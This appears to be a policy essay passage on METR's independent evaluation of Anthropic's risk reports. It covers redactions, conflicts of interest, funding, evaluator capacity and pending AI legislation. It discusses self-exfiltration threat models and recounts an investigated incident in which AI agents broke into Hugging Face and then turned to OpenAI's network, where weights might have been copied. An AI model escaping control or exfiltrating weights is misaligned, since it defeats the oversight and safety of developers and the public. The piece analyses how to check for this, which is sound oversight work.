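METR's access revealed uncertainty that readers of Anthropic's public report would not have seen. In that report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more hesitant private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

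METR used the private figures to calculate that progress on one leading indicator had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic had described the result as less than two, and METR thought that calling it about two would have informed readers better. The wording matters because a doubling that plausibly came from automated research would cross a threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR needed to see what Anthropic had written privately to discover this discrepancy, since testing a model would not have revealed it, and it needed Anthropic's permission to publish enough for readers to understand it.

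In a similar study of self-exfiltration, a company would have a stronger case for redactions, since a description of a weakness in its network could help someone steal the weights. But the evaluator could probably still publish how many unauthorised transfers it attempted, how many the controls blocked and how long staff took to notice the rest. If the evaluator and the company agreed in advance to publish these figures, the company could not decide to withhold them after seeing the results.

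### Does METR depend too much on the companies?

A commenter under METR's summary of the pilot argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's own account partly supports this view. METR says its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. For instance, it had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

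Leaving out weak claims is usually good practice, but an evaluator might drop weak criticisms while keeping equally weak praise. Its report would then be too favourable even if every sentence in it were true. Readers know about this possibility because METR has been open, but they can't measure how much difference it made.

Critics also point to social ties between evaluators and companies. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on responsible scaling policies before joining Anthropic, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Such ties could make it harder for an evaluator to tell a company that its models are too dangerous to use. They don't show that METR softened any finding, and in a small field most of the qualified people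 will know each other.

METR says its conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Cotra thinks publishing the evidence also helps, because companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. That protection is weakest when a company redacts the most important evidence, as Anthropic did in November.

METR's published reviews are the best reply to the critics. In its review of Anthropic's February section on automated research, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. It published both reviews and recommended the original, so Anthropic could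 improve its report without erasing the criticism.

But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in that review, and did so again in November when it considered the same risk. Neither case shows what would happen if METR concluded that the risk was high. Both organisations would then be under much more pressure, and METR could not make Anthropic stop using the model. It could only publish its conclusion and hope that customers, staff or governments acted on it.

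Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could also put pressure on the company, because it can request an external review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Another difficulty is that there are few evaluators. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff, excluding its leadership. The November assessment took about 27.5 person-weeks and covered one question at one company, whereas METR's October proposal has three parts. If each part took as much work, studying all three at four companies twice a year would take 660 person-weeks (27.5 × 3 × 4 × 2), or about 14 people working 48 weeks each. METR might manage that, but it would occupy about half of its technical staff and leave fewer people to investigate incidents or develop new tests.

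Even then, the public would depend heavily on one organisation's judgement. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence would make it much easier to tell a sound conclusion from an idiosyncratic one. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would be especially helpful if several evaluators had to compare results.

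### Who pays for the work

METR depends mainly on donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports roughly $17 million from its first institutional-scale funding. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the previous six months, more than four times as much. It plans to spend the new money on risk assessments, incident investigations, tests of monitoring systems and research on AI agents' abilities.

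With that much money, METR may now find it harder to hire people than to pay them. It needs skilled machine-learning researchers and engineers, but AI companies want the same people and can offer them shares. An evaluator that accepted such shares would lose some of its independence. People who leave a company for METR may bring useful knowledge of how that company works, but also friendships and loyalties there, so hiring them can help METR fill jobs while making it less independent.

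METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from their employees or at their direction. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss of control. METR's summary of the donation rule covers employees of frontier companies but does not mention investors, who may also profit when a company does well.

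Companies give METR free use of their models. OpenAI did so for the Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic did so for the November assessment, where METR used the models mostly to analyse data. METR could now afford to buy some of this usage if a company stopped providing it. It could not buy access to unreleased models, incident records or private risk reports, because no company sells that access.

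Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial part of that standard. Its operational dependence is much harder to avoid, because nobody can examine Anthropic's internal systems unless Anthropic gives them access, voluntarily or under a legal requirement.

### Giving the evaluators more authority

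Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This could extend outside evaluation to developers that have so far shared little. But the pledge lets each company choose its evaluator and the terms. A company could claim to have kept the pledge by allowing a short test before each release, even though its models might already have run for months inside the company, where their weights are stored.

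Accreditation would let the state make some of those choices. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to seek an evaluator, and the state could judge whether the evaluator was competent. Under any such system, developers may look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to check the certifiers' work and be willing to remove the bad ones.

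A federal incident investigator would help with a different problem, which is getting evidence that a company hasn't volunteered. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, can demand evidence without an invitation from the airline. METR had no such power when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and its evidence covered only events before the agents turned to OpenAI's own network. A public investigator could have examined what the agents did there and checked whether any copies of the weights had left. It would arrive too late to prevent a successful escape, but it could learn from failed attempts and near misses, including ones a company would rather not publicise.

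The bills before Congress would go further. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that matter for self-exfiltration:

- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to measure a company's safeguards against.
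- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would be a strong check on misuse, but a model could try to escape during internal use, before the company asks for approval.
- **SAFE AI Act:** this discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine how a model works near its own weights. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

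Evaluators with legal powers would not have to soften their reports to keep their access, and a company could not withhold evidence from them by calling it commercially sensitive. The evaluators might still have to keep that evidence from the public, but a second organisation would have seen it. But a government evaluator has no better test than METR does of whether a model would try to escape, and an approval based on a poor test could give people false confidence.

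Cotra thinks that the industry will probably need shared safety standards enforced on every company, including internationally, but that the evidence needed to write them doesn't exist yet. Anthropic also wants legislation. White's letter cites five principles that Dario Amodei set out earlier that week, including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves.

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the recent trend continued, the time horizon of the best models would grow about 32-fold in that time (five doublings of 3.6 months each). Until a law like this takes effect, outside checks on the next few generations of American models will depend mostly on what the companies agree to.
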